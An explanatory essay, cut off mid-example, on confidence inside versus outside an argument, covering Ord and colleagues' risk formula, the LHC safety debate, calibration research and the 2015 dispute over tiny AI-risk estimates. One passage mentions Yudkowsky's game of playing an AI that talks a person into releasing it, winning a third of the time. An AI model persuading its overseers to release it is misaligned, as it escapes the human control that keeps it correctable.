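# Confidence inside and outside an argument, and what it implies for estimates of AI risk

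## The distinction and the formula behind it

A calculation may put the odds against an event at a billion to one, but a person who finds it convincing can still have good reason to think the event far more likely, because the calculation could be wrong. The calculation's probability is the confidence inside the argument, and the person's is the confidence outside it. Scott Alexander (2010), writing as Yvain on the forum LessWrong, drew this distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Two years earlier, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008) had expressed the same idea as an equation for assessing catastrophic risks in *Probing the Improbable*. Since 2015, people worried about artificial intelligence have used this idea to challenge those who put the risk from AI at one in a million or far less.

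A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. Their prior is their credence before considering a given argument or piece of evidence. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About 90% of the statements a well-calibrated person makes with 90% confidence are true. The internal probability of an event is the probability an argument or model gives for it, assuming the argument is sound. The external probability is the credence a person should have in the event after allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed.

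### An election and a living cell

Alexander asks readers to imagine that all they know about an election is that a model from FiveThirtyEight, a site that forecasts elections from polls, gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. His own confidence in the incumbent would be well below that figure, because more than once in a billion times, a confused political scientist writes a model unrelated to reality, a programmer leaves in a bug that ruins the output, or someone on the staff swaps the two candidates' numbers when posting them. Nearly all of the incumbent's chance of losing therefore comes from possible errors in the forecast rather than from the one-in-a-billion upset that the model allows for.

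Alexander took a real example of someone skipping this step from an online discussion of creationism. A participant estimated that a living cell needs 60,000 proteins in roughly 100 combinations, put the chance of their assembling at random at 1 in 10^4,478,296, and concluded that the odds in favour of a divine creator were 10^4,478,296 to 1. For scale, Alexander imagined a person who had made one statement every Planck interval (an extremely short unit of time) since the Big Bang, each on a question as hard as the origin of cells, without ever being wrong. Even that record would correspond to a chance of error of about 1 in 10^61, far larger than 1 in 10^4,478,296.

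Alexander did not dispute the creationist's arithmetic. The creationist's mistake was to treat the probability that all the parts of a cell fall into place by pure chance as the probability that life arises without God. Evolutionary biologists do not think cells arose that way, so the number, however small, hardly bears on the question.

### The equation

Ord and colleagues begin with a reader who has a report on some possible catastrophe in hand. The report's authors conclude that the probability is one in a billion. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The authors have estimated P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The reader wants P(X), and the axioms of probability connect the two:

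P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The sign ¬ means "not", so P(¬A) is the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|¬A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it is flawed. P(X|A) is the internal probability and P(X) is the external one. The right-hand side averages the probabilities of the catastrophe if the argument holds and if it fails, weighted by the reader's credence in each case.

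Suppose the argument looks so solid that the reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first term is then 10^-9 × 0.999, just under one in a billion. The second is 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million. The sum is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be roughly a thousand to one that the argument was flawed.

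The report's own number has almost no influence on this result. If that number were one in a trillion, or even zero, the reader's answer would still be about one in a million, because the second term sets a minimum. The same arithmetic applies to the election. Someone who thinks the model has a one in a thousand chance of being broken, and who would call the race a coin toss without the model, should give the incumbent about a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing.

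The correction soon stops mattering as estimates become less extreme. Ord and colleagues note that it might change 10% to 10.001%, which is negligible, but might also double an estimate of 0.001%. They add that the extra analysis is worthwhile only when the stakes are very high. An additional one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same increase in the chance of a house fire does not.

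### How often arguments fail

To roughly estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientific papers are retracted. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, the raw retraction rate is 6.3 × 10^-5, or about 1 in 16,000. A statistical model published in 2007 suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals retract a paper only when its flaw is serious and somebody notices it, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

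Ord and colleagues used hospital data to estimate how often people make calculation errors, because hospital staff do simple sums with lives at stake. Across several studies, errors affected a median of about 5% of drug administrations, and between 15% and 40% of those errors concerned the dose, which gives a dose error rate of 1 to 2%. People who estimate catastrophic risks are probably better at arithmetic than hospital staff and have more time to check it. But Ord and colleagues doubt that they are better by many orders of magnitude, and think it reasonable to assume a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

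These are loose proxies, because physics may well have a lower error rate than biomedicine, as Ord and colleagues concede, and a misrounded statistic seldom overturns a paper's conclusion. P(¬A) enters the answer only when multiplied by P(X|¬A), so a reader who counts every slip as a flaw will get a high P(¬A) but must pair it with a low P(X|¬A), since most slips do not change the conclusion.

An argument can also fail in places other than its arithmetic. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculation that gets a number out of the model. If T, M and C stand for "the theory is adequate", "the model is adequate" and "the calculation is correct", the probability that the whole argument is sound is P(T)P(M|T)P(C). Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody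 yet knew of radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The Los Alamos designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory and knew how high the stakes were, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

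They also apply the method to their own paper, since it is an argument too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. The reader in the first example should then assign a probability of 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about one in ten million, which is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

### Errors in both directions

An obvious reply is that a flawed argument may err either way. Perhaps the bug in the election model hid the incumbent's true chance of 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Alexander answers from the prior. Someone who knows nothing about a two-way race starts at 50%, and only information can move them away from it. If the information turns out to be weak, they slide back towards 50%. As a check, he imagines an insane person who reports a hallucination in which an angel gave the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion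 chance. Nobody would adopt the angel's figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. (Alexander exempts cases like a lottery, where a misunderstanding of the rules is no more likely to favour one ticket than another.)

Ord and colleagues reply that P(X) is a weighted average of P(X|A) and P(X|¬A), so the correction raises the estimate whenever P(X|¬A) is higher than P(X|A). When P(X|A) is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher. They grant that the objection would succeed against an arbitrary, middling estimate. For estimates very close to 1, the correction lowers the probability.

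Errors of equal proportion don't cancel out either. Suppose a flawed report puts the risk at one in a billion, and this figure is as likely to be a thousand times too high as a thousand times too low. The right figure is then either one in a trillion or one in a million. The average of those is about one in two million, which is five hundred times the report's figure. The possible underestimate dominates the average because the true probability can be far more than one in a billion above the report's figure, but no more than one in a billion below it.

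### The Large Hadron Collider

Both works use the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as their test case. The LHC, at CERN near Geneva, collides beams of protons at energies that no earlier machine had reached. Before it started, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. People had earlier worried that particle accelerators might make the vacuum collapse into a lower energy state, or produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the planet into more strangelets.

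The standard reassurance was the cosmic-ray argument. High-energy particles from space, many with more energy than the LHC can supply, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them. The argument has a gap because a cosmic ray hits matter that is nearly at rest, so whatever comes out of the collision keeps moving fast, and a black hole made this way might fly through the Earth without harming it. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough to remain in the Earth.

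In 2008, the physicists Giddings and Mangano, who examined the risk for CERN, closed this gap with a longer argument about white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to capture even fast black holes, and if such holes could consume the Earth quickly, the stars would die far sooner than astronomers observe. Ord and colleagues admire the structure of this analysis. Giddings and Mangano argue first that any black holes would evaporate, then that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, and only then turn to the stars. Each step covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, so P(¬A) for the whole case can shrink, though it never reaches zero.

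An earlier collider shows why it is worth estimating the chance that a safety argument is flawed. A key part of the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven put the risk from strangelets below 2 × 10^-9 per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument, and even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. Tegmark and Bostrom did point out a flaw in 2005. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still very low, under 10^-12 per year, but by then the collider had been running for five years with the flaw uncorrected.

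In *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog shortly before the LHC's launch, Ord (2008) raised the more basic objection that the official figures, such as 1 in 50 million for a strangelet disaster, assumed that current physics was correct. Physicists already knew that their theories fail to combine relativity with quantum mechanics properly, and they had built the LHC to learn more about the conditions where that failure matters.

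Alexander came to the collider example separately, through komponisto's LessWrong thread *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010), which discussed a puzzle in which a stranger threatens astronomically large harm unless the victim hands over a small sum. In the comments, Alexander remarked that there had been reasonable worries about the LHC destroying the universe. Another commenter, David_Gerard, asked for a citation, and a long argument followed. David_Gerard put the chance of disaster at no more than 1 in 3 × 10^22, because the Earth had survived 3 × 10^22 collisions of LHC strength. A third commenter, Kingreaper, counted 10^25. These counts are evidence about the collider only to the extent that the past collisions resemble the experiment.

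Alexander described the problem of slow black holes and offered David_Gerard a bet on whether a significant share of the relevant physicists took it seriously. Alexander would pay one dollar if he had made the problem up, and David_Gerard would pay ten thousand if he had not. David_Gerard did not take the bet. Alexander reasoned that anyone unwilling to back the cosmic-ray argument at ten thousand to one could hardly use it to justify odds of a billion to one. He added that if an infallible predictor announced, the day before the switch-on, that humanity would perish the next day, someone with a credence of 1 in 3 × 10^22 would have to put it down to coincidence. Two readers of the thread urged him to turn this comment into a post.

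Alexander published *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* on 16 December 2010. He says the collider discussion arose in the Pascal's mugging thread, and he links at the top to "Infinite Certainty", Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay against claims of complete certainty. He does not cite Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, and nothing in the post indicates that he had drawn on their paper. It came up in the comments, where one person half-remembered an article on the LHC with a similar conclusion and another gave its title.

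### What a 99% reliable argument can do

Alexander draws a rule of thumb from the collider case. If a person is only 99% sure that the cosmic-ray argument is sound, the argument can lower their probability of disaster by a factor of 100, not 10^20.

This assumes that learning the argument was flawed would return the person to their prior. If the argument is sound, disaster is practically impossible, so the first term of the equation vanishes and P(X) = 0.01 × P(X|¬A). That equals a hundredth of the prior only if P(X|¬A) equals the prior, in which case a prior of 1 in 1,000 would fall to 1 in 100,000. If P(X|¬A) were a tenth of the prior, the same 99% confidence would reduce the probability a thousandfold. If discovering a flaw raised the person's estimate of the collider's danger above the prior, the reduction would be less than a hundredfold.

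Alexander had stated the assumption openly in the thread, telling David_Gerard that anyone with a tiny final probability was claiming that the chance their arguments were wrong was at most that probability divided by the prior. Vladimir Nesov replied that the LHC can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. Alexander's rule allows for this by dividing by the prior, but that leaves open whether the prior is the right number to divide by. His own estimate depends heavily on the prior. He began at one in a million and then deferred to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had said 1 in 50 million. If that figure rested only on 99% trust in the cosmic-ray argument, his prior would have to be about 1 in 500,000, meaning he was already confident the LHC was safe before considering the argument.

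Ord and colleagues ask how low P(X|¬A) would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable, without estimating its actual value. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population they assume, so the expected number of deaths is at least 6.5 × 10^9 × P(X). For illustration, they set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths, which requires P(X|¬A)P(¬A) to stay below about 1.5 × 10^-7. They then assume that P(¬A) is only 10^-4, meaning that one in 10,000 arguments of similar apparent merit would contain a serious error. Even then, P(X|¬A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and called for further work by a group with expertise beyond physics. The collider has since run without disaster, but this would have been almost certain even if the risk had been at their limit of about one in 6.7 million.

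A commenter under Alexander's post tried to supply the missing argument, at least for black holes. The established Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity do not predict black holes at the LHC's energies. Only string theory does, in versions where gravity grows much stronger at tiny distances, and it also implies that small black holes evaporate very fast. Rejecting string theory therefore removes the reason to expect black holes and lowers the probability of disaster. The danger would be real only if there were a theory in which the holes form but evaporate far more slowly, it was at least as simple as the theories physicists now use, and physicists had overlooked it for decades. The commenter thought that each of these conditions made the others harder to meet.

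This is a good reply because it gives reasons about P(X|¬A), which Ord and colleagues had mostly said they didn't know. It doesn't cover every case under ¬A, though. Black holes might form as string theory predicts even if the account of their evaporation is wrong, and unknown physics might do damage without black holes. On that last possibility, steven0461, a participant in the thread, observed that the end of the world is unlike an arbitrary absurdity such as the LHC producing dragons, because any sufficiently violent change in physical conditions would cause it.

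The commenter's reasoning can also be wrong. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in it and would put P(X|¬A) at 1% if it failed. The reader's overall estimate of P(X|¬A) is then about 0.01%, well below the 0.15% that Ord and colleagues required. With their P(¬A) of 10^-4, the risk of disaster is about one in a hundred million. That would be low enough to switch the machine on under their illustrative limit, but it is still about fourteen orders of magnitude above 1 in 3 × 10^22.

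## How extreme a probability can be justified

An argument with a one in a hundred chance of being flawed cannot justify a probability of 1 in 3 × 10^22 to anyone who didn't already think the disaster almost impossible. It is less clear whether people can ever be reliable enough to justify one in a million, or even one in 10,000. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays formed the core of the forum LessWrong, doubted that they could justify one in 10,000 even for some simple arithmetic. Others on the forum thought he had gone too far, and he later warned against excessive doubt himself.

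### A million equally doubtful statements

In *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains calibration with what can be called the equal-statements test. Someone who is 99.99% confident in a claim is asserting that they could make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and make about one error. Yudkowsky thinks "2 + 2 = 4" might pass at that level, because it is extremely simple and everybody takes it for granted. He doesn't think "53 is a prime number" would pass if the other 9,999 statements each had to be checked by a new method, rather than being more claims about primes.

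One-in-a-million doubt requires a million such statements, which would take about a year of talking for 16 hours a day at one statement every 20 seconds. Yudkowsky says a trillion statements would take a hundred human lifetimes, but at the same rate they would take about 950,000 years.

He guesses that if 2 + 2 = 4 is true at all, it is always and exactly true, but he does not claim absolute confidence in it. The test concerns the person making the claim, who might have misremembered or hallucinated the evidence for it.

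Peter de Blanc (2008) illustrated the point with a chat log in a blog post also called *Infinite Certainty*. An online acquaintance, SquallMage, said that 7 was prime with probability 1 and agreed to pay $100 if it ever turned out not to be. De Blanc then offered the same deal on other numbers. SquallMage accepted it for 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47, and correctly refused it for 27, 33, 39 and 49. The thirteenth number SquallMage accepted, after eight seconds, was 51, which is not prime because it equals 3 × 17. SquallMage blamed the mistake on having gone 24 hours without sleep.

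### How far away certainty is

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the usual way of writing probabilities makes certainty look closer than it is. A probability P corresponds to odds of P/(1 − P), so 90% is 9 to 1. Ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds is the log-odds in decibels, which is 0 for 50%, about 40 for 99.99% and about 50 for 99.999%. Although 99.99% and 99.999% look almost identical as percentages, they are about 10 decibels apart, while 50.2% and 50.3% are only about 0.02 decibels apart.

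The distance between two credences on this scale is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Evidence that is 100 times likelier if a claim is true than if it is false amounts to 20 decibels, and raises the claim's probability from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. Going from 50% down to one in a million takes 60 decibels. Probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, so no finite amount of evidence can justify them, and no evidence could change the mind of a person who held one.

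In these units, Alexander's rule of thumb from the collider case is that an argument a person trusts at 99% can lower a small prior by about 20 decibels. Lowering it by 200 decibels, a factor of 10^20, requires correspondingly more trust in the argument. The log-odds scale allows this, since it excludes only probabilities of 0 and 1. Experiments can partly settle how close people can get to either.

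### How often people are wrong when they are sure

*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (Plous, 1993) describes a series of experiments on extreme confidence that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in 1977. In the first, people answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and gave the probability that they were right. When they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right only 70 to 85% of the time. In the second, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and stated their confidence as odds. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85 to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1.

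Alexander later gave somewhat different figures for experiments with true-or-false questions. By his account, people who say they are 99% confident are wrong about 20% of the time, those who put their chance of error at 1 in 100,000 are wrong 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million are wrong 5% of the time. The last figure is at most half the 10 to 15% in the causes-of-death experiment, but it is still 50,000 times the error rate that people claimed. On his figures, the extra confidence carries some information, but far less than the stated probabilities imply, because moving from 99% confidence to a one-in-a-million chance of error cuts the claimed error rate by a factor of 10,000 and the actual one by a factor of four.

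People are most overconfident on the hardest questions and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Kevin Dorst (2023) mentions a test of about 200 people on questions such as whether Denver or Phoenix has more inhabitants. Their average confidence was 75%, but they got 45% right. Random guessing would have got about 50% right, which suggests that many of the questions were misleading.

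Dorst argues that poor calibration doesn't by itself show that people are irrational. A student whose teacher handed out an outdated textbook will be confidently wrong about geography even if she reasons well. In another of his examples, an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and somebody draws one coin and tosses it ten times. You can rationally be 60% confident that each toss will land heads, yet either all ten will or none will. This is why Yudkowsky needs his million statements to be independent, since statements that all rest on one assumption can all fail together.

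This defence of people's rationality does little to justify a claim of one-in-a-million doubt, because a rational person who relies on a bad textbook will still be wrong. Dorst himself thinks calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgements were, and so to how to do better.

Some people do avoid overconfidence. Plous lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters, all of whom regularly find out whether they were right. Fischhoff notes in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, that it rains 70% of the time when forecasters give a 70% chance. But 70% forecasts are easy to check within a few months, whereas a forecaster who made one prediction a day would need more than 2,700 years to make a million of them.

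Yudkowsky deliberately left the calibration experiments out of *Infinite Certainty*. He had seen people who learned of them without preparation turn them into a "Fully General Counterargument", which they remembered whenever they wanted to discount an opponent's confidence and forgot when considering their own opinions. The experiments count equally against being almost certain that a catastrophe will happen and being almost certain that it won't.

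### Being sure of one thing

In *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime* (2013), Chris Hallquist rejected the equal-statements test. He begins by proving that 53 is prime. A composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 53 is less than 8, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking. None of them divides 53. Hallquist says this makes him at least 99.99% confident.

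Hallquist's objection builds on a comment by Stuart Armstrong under Yudkowsky's essay. Armstrong had said that when he was 99.9999% sure of something, he believed that a list of a million equally certain statements could exist, not that he could write one. Hallquist agrees that if a well-calibrated person is 99.99% certain of 10,000 independent statements, about one of them should be false. But he argues that someone who is 99.99% certain of one statement couldn't necessarily come up with 9,999 more, because they would run out of equally good statements or get tired and careless. Hallquist tried to type such a list and soon wrote "1 + 0 = 10" when he meant "1 + 9 = 10". In his view, SquallMage lost the $100 by not checking 51 as carefully as the game required, and this is no reason to doubt that 7 is prime.

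Hallquist is right that the ability to produce a long list is a poor measure of confidence in one item on it. But people still need a way to tell a careful judgement from a careless one, and SquallMage seems to have felt no less sure about 51 than about 47. They can check the proof that 53 is prime, because it has four short steps that anyone can repeat or do on a calculator. An argument about cosmic rays and black holes has many more steps, and some depend on physics that nobody can check directly. Armstrong's version of the test still applies there. To claim a one-in-a-million chance of error, a person has to believe that about one in a million arguments as good as this one would lead to a false conclusion.

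Hallquist also quotes Yudkowsky admitting that his own judgements were inconsistent. Yudkowsky said he would be much more alarmed by a lottery device with a one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider, which implies that he put the collider's risk well below one in a million. Yet he did not think he could make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which implies a higher risk. He found the same inconsistency when he compared a lottery device with a one in a billion chance of destroying the world to a device that would destroy it if the Judeo-Christian God existed. He didn't know how to resolve the inconsistency, and refused to adjust one of the judgements just to make them match.

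Hallquist takes this as evidence against the test. Part of the conflict may come from counting flawed arguments instead of false conclusions, which are what the test measures. Suppose one in 1,000 arguments as good as the collider's is flawed, and that a flawed one leaves a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. A million such arguments would include about 1,000 flawed ones, but the expected number of disasters would be only 0.1. A person who pictures the thousand flaws will feel unable to pass the test even though the risk for each argument is one in ten million. Feelings of alarm are also imprecise, since few people can feel the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred million.

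Hallquist warns against saying 99.9% when one means "practically certain", because the difference matters in practice. Someone who took a 0.1% risk of death every day would on average be dead within three years, and someone who mistakenly thought leaving the house was that dangerous might never go out. He distinguishes risks of around 1% from risks of around one in a million, such as dying on a 100-mile car journey, and from possibilities too remote to matter, such as demons overrunning the Earth. He also thinks the habit of treating 99% as certainty makes it hard for people to think about existential risk, because they struggle with the idea that a scenario can be 99% certain not to happen and still deserve attention.

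### The Amanda Knox estimate

A similar dispute arose in the comments under *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. Alexander said he was unsure how low to put the probability that God exists. He knew the arguments for a very low number, but thought that if he used arguments that subtle a million times, on questions that confused him as much, he would be wrong at least once. The commenter komponisto, who had written a post called "Advancing Certainty", replied that past mistakes with weaker arguments were no reason to distrust a stronger one. By this reasoning, Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth doesn't show that today's physicists are unreliable, unless physicists have learned nothing since.

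Alexander answered that a modern physicist who has learned from Kelvin's mistakes belongs in the same group as all the past scientists who had learned from their predecessors' mistakes, and that this group may include Kelvin. He suggested checking whether physicists in 1950 predicted the next fifty years better than physicists in 1850 had predicted theirs. If they did, today's physicists could expect to do better still, but not if the success rate had stayed the same.

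komponisto's main example was Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court had convicted of murder in 2009. After studying the case in detail, komponisto had put the probability of Knox's guilt at 0.001, then backed away from the number when others on LessWrong called it overconfident, and now regretted doing so. An estimate of 0.1 or 0.3 was reasonable for someone who had read about the case for a few minutes and knew only that it was a controversial conviction with a plausible defence. It was not reasonable for someone who knew the evidence well. In komponisto's view, the critics had never engaged with that evidence. They had treated 0.001 as too confident in itself.

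Alexander still did not believe that komponisto could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once, even with a computer to prevent fatigue. Another commenter pointed out that the thousand trials should all be ones komponisto would consider equally clear after careful study, and that ordinary judges also decide hard cases. This is Armstrong's point again, and it makes 0.001 easier to defend. Italy's highest court acquitted Knox in 2015, but a single case can't settle the argument, because even her innocence would favour an estimate of 0.001 over one of 0.1 by only 1.11 to 1.

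Alexander proposed to settle the matter with a long series of factual questions and a logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors heavily. He had taken a similar test the day before and missed two out of ten questions at 96% confidence. Under a standard logarithmic score, a person who says 99.9999% instead of 99% gains about 0.04 decibels for each right answer and loses 40 more decibels for each wrong one, so one error in about 900 answers cancels the gain. Such a test could show fairly quickly that someone's 99.9999% confidence was unjustified, but confirming that it was justified would take millions of questions.

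### Too much doubt

In 2009 Yudkowsky named underconfidence as one of the three great sins of rationalists. People who learn about a bias sometimes overcorrect for it, and someone who has read about a hundred experiments on overconfidence may not know when to stop correcting. He recommended testing one's abilities wherever possible. He had tested his own in a game where he played an artificial intelligence trying to talk a person into releasing it, and he won one time in three when large sums of money were at stake. As a child he had needed practice maths tests to discover that he was lowering his scores by rubbing out correct answers, and the scores rose once he trusted his first instincts.

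In 2017 Yudkowsky argued against what he called modest epistemology, the view that people should give their own reasoning little weight when others disagree, since everyone thinks they reason well. In the version he attacked, people who believe they have a good method of reasoning should consider only how often people with that belief are wrong. They should ignore the details of their method, because a crank would also claim to have a good one. He replied that probability theory requires people to use all their evidence, including what they know about their own methods and record. He also argued that the modest rule would oblige an atheist to move towards the majority's belief in God. Under the same rule, he said, a superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because most of those who have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human were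 patients.

The difficulty of estimating P(¬A), the probability that an argument is unsound, limits how people can use the equation from Ord and colleagues. Their retraction rates are a reasonable starting point, but a reader who has checked the argument should also use what they learned from checking it. Narrowing the comparison to more similar arguments leaves fewer past cases from which to measure an error rate. A record of 200 good judgements can support a claim of 99% reliability, but no individual has a record that could support an error rate of one in a million. A probability that small has to rest on something other than the person's track record.

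### Lotteries and large spaces of possibilities

A lottery provides such a basis, and Alexander exempts it from the correction. If a billion people each hold one ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. A rigged draw is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else, so P(X|¬A) is also one in a billion, and the overall estimate stays the same however large P(¬A) is.

The exception also depends on the errors being symmetrical. Alexander imagines a commissioner who decides that everyone is a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, and if its probability is greater than one in a billion, most of Bob's chance comes from it. Even a lottery estimate can therefore need correcting when a mistake in the model would raise every ticket's chance of winning at once.

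Evidence can also easily overcome a low prior of this kind. Hallquist discusses the Christian apologist William Lane Craig, who objects to the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Craig argues that people readily believe a news report of last night's lottery numbers, although any particular set of numbers was extremely unlikely. A commenter on Hallquist's post explained why they are right to believe it. Suppose there are a million possible results and reports are only nine times as likely to be true as false. A false report could have given any of the other results, so it had only about a one in a million chance of giving this one. The report is therefore about nine million times likelier if the result is correct, which raises a one in a million prior to 90%. Reports of miracles are weaker evidence, because people who invent or imagine a miracle tend to produce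 the kind of story that believers expect.

The same reasoning applies to claims that take up a small part of a large space of possibilities. Alexander later compared it to darts. If half the target were red, only a superb player could promise to hit red with a one in a million chance of missing, but anyone could if all but a millionth of the target were red. A detailed religious doctrine is one of countless possible doctrines, and giving it a 50% probability because it is either true or false ignores the others. One of the first commenters under Alexander's 2010 post feared that general warnings against tiny probabilities would encourage this mistake.

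Counting possibilities works only if there is reason to treat them as about equally likely. Alexander's counterexample was that about 150 million Americans were eligible to be president, but Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the next election was not one in 150 million. Alexander would start instead from Clinton's lead in the polls and how often candidates with such a lead win. The creationist's calculation about the living cell fails for a related reason.

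A long shared record can also justify a small probability. Alexander supposed that 5,000 great theorems had each stood for an average of 200 years under heavy scrutiny, which would make a million theorem-years without a disproof. He concluded that the chance of someone disproving Pythagoras' theorem next year is below one in a million. The record is slightly too short for that, because even if the true rate were three disproofs per million theorem-years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Still, it supports a probability of roughly that size, which no individual's record could.

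### Doubt about doubt

If any argument may be wrong, so may the estimate of its reliability, and the doubts can seem endless. Suppose an argument makes someone 90% confident in a claim, and they are 90% sure the argument is sound. Multiplying the two gives 81%. If they are only 90% sure of that step too, they get 72.9%, and enough repetitions would reduce confidence in any claim to nearly zero.

The multiplication can't be right, because it would also lower the probability of the opposite claim. After one round the claim would stand at 81% and its negation at 9%, but the two must add up to 100%. The missing 10% is the probability that the argument is flawed, in which case the claim could still be true. If the person would give the claim 50% without the argument, the full equation gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The doubt moves the estimate towards the prior of 50% rather than towards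 zero.

Repeating even the correct calculation with the same 10% would count the same doubt twice, since P(¬A) should already include every way in which the argument might fail. A second round gives 0.824, a third gives about 0.79, and further rounds move the figure towards 0.5, where the argument would no longer affect the estimate.

Uncertainty about P(¬A) does not justify correcting the estimate again. If the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the two estimates are 0.88 and 0.84, and their average is still 0.86. Doubt about whether the correction was justified moves the estimate back up. With a 10% chance that the original 90% should have stood, the result is 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.864. Ord and colleagues allowed for their own paper being wrong, which likewise moved the reader's estimate back towards the report's.

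The person should lower the estimate further only if they find a source of error they had overlooked. If each new doubt is much smaller than the last, say 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%, the estimate settles at about 0.856. If they keep finding new doubts of 10% each, the original P(¬A) was far too low, and they should replace it with a single figure that covers all of them.

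## The 2015 case against tiny estimates of AI risk

In August 2015, several people who doubted that AI was dangerous expressed their doubt in numbers. One article used a figure of around 10^-66, and other critics suggested one in a million or one in a billion. None of them had a lottery or a long record of similar cases to base such a number on. Alexander replied in two posts on his blog, Slate Star Codex, where he applied his 2010 argument to AI. But the 10^-66 figure did not measure the risk from AI, which makes it harder to judge than his first post suggests.

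### What Matthews's number measured

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, wrote *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) after attending EA Global, a conference for effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Matthews worried that a movement that had begun by fighting global poverty was turning to research on AI risk. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

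Their reasoning depended on how many people could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated 10^52 if humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate brains on computers. With that many lives at stake, even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction seems worth more than saving a billion people today. Matthews objected that people could defend almost anything this way. In a passage that Ball (2021) reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, Matthews imagined a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to prevent extinction. Anyone who multiplies the probability of success by the number of lives at stake should pay, however unlikely the wizard is to be honest.

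Matthews also complained that the probabilities were made up. A gift of $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, might reduce the chance of AI killing everyone by 10^-17, or by only 10^-65. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the first reduction would save an expected 10^35 lives and the second only 10^-13. Matthews did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to tell which figure was right.

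Both numbers measured how much one donation might change the risk. Matthews gave no estimate of the risk itself, and he offered the smaller number only as one that nobody could rule out.

### A tornado, a meteorite and two lotteries

Alexander agreed that multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs was philosophically shaky, and said the AI risk movement rarely relied on it. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, his first Slate Star Codex post on the subject, he objected to Matthews's smaller number, which he read as 10^-66 (Matthews's multiplication implies 10^-65). He wrote that "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number".

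He asked readers to compare the chance that a $1,000 donation helps researchers avert a disaster with the chance of a freak accident. In the accident, a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when a tornado lifts him into the air. A meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and a terrorist bomb blows up the building. A newspaper lands on his face, reporting that the 2016 election between Trump and Sanders has ended in a tie. The winning Powerball numbers in the paper match his ticket, and he won the same lottery last week.

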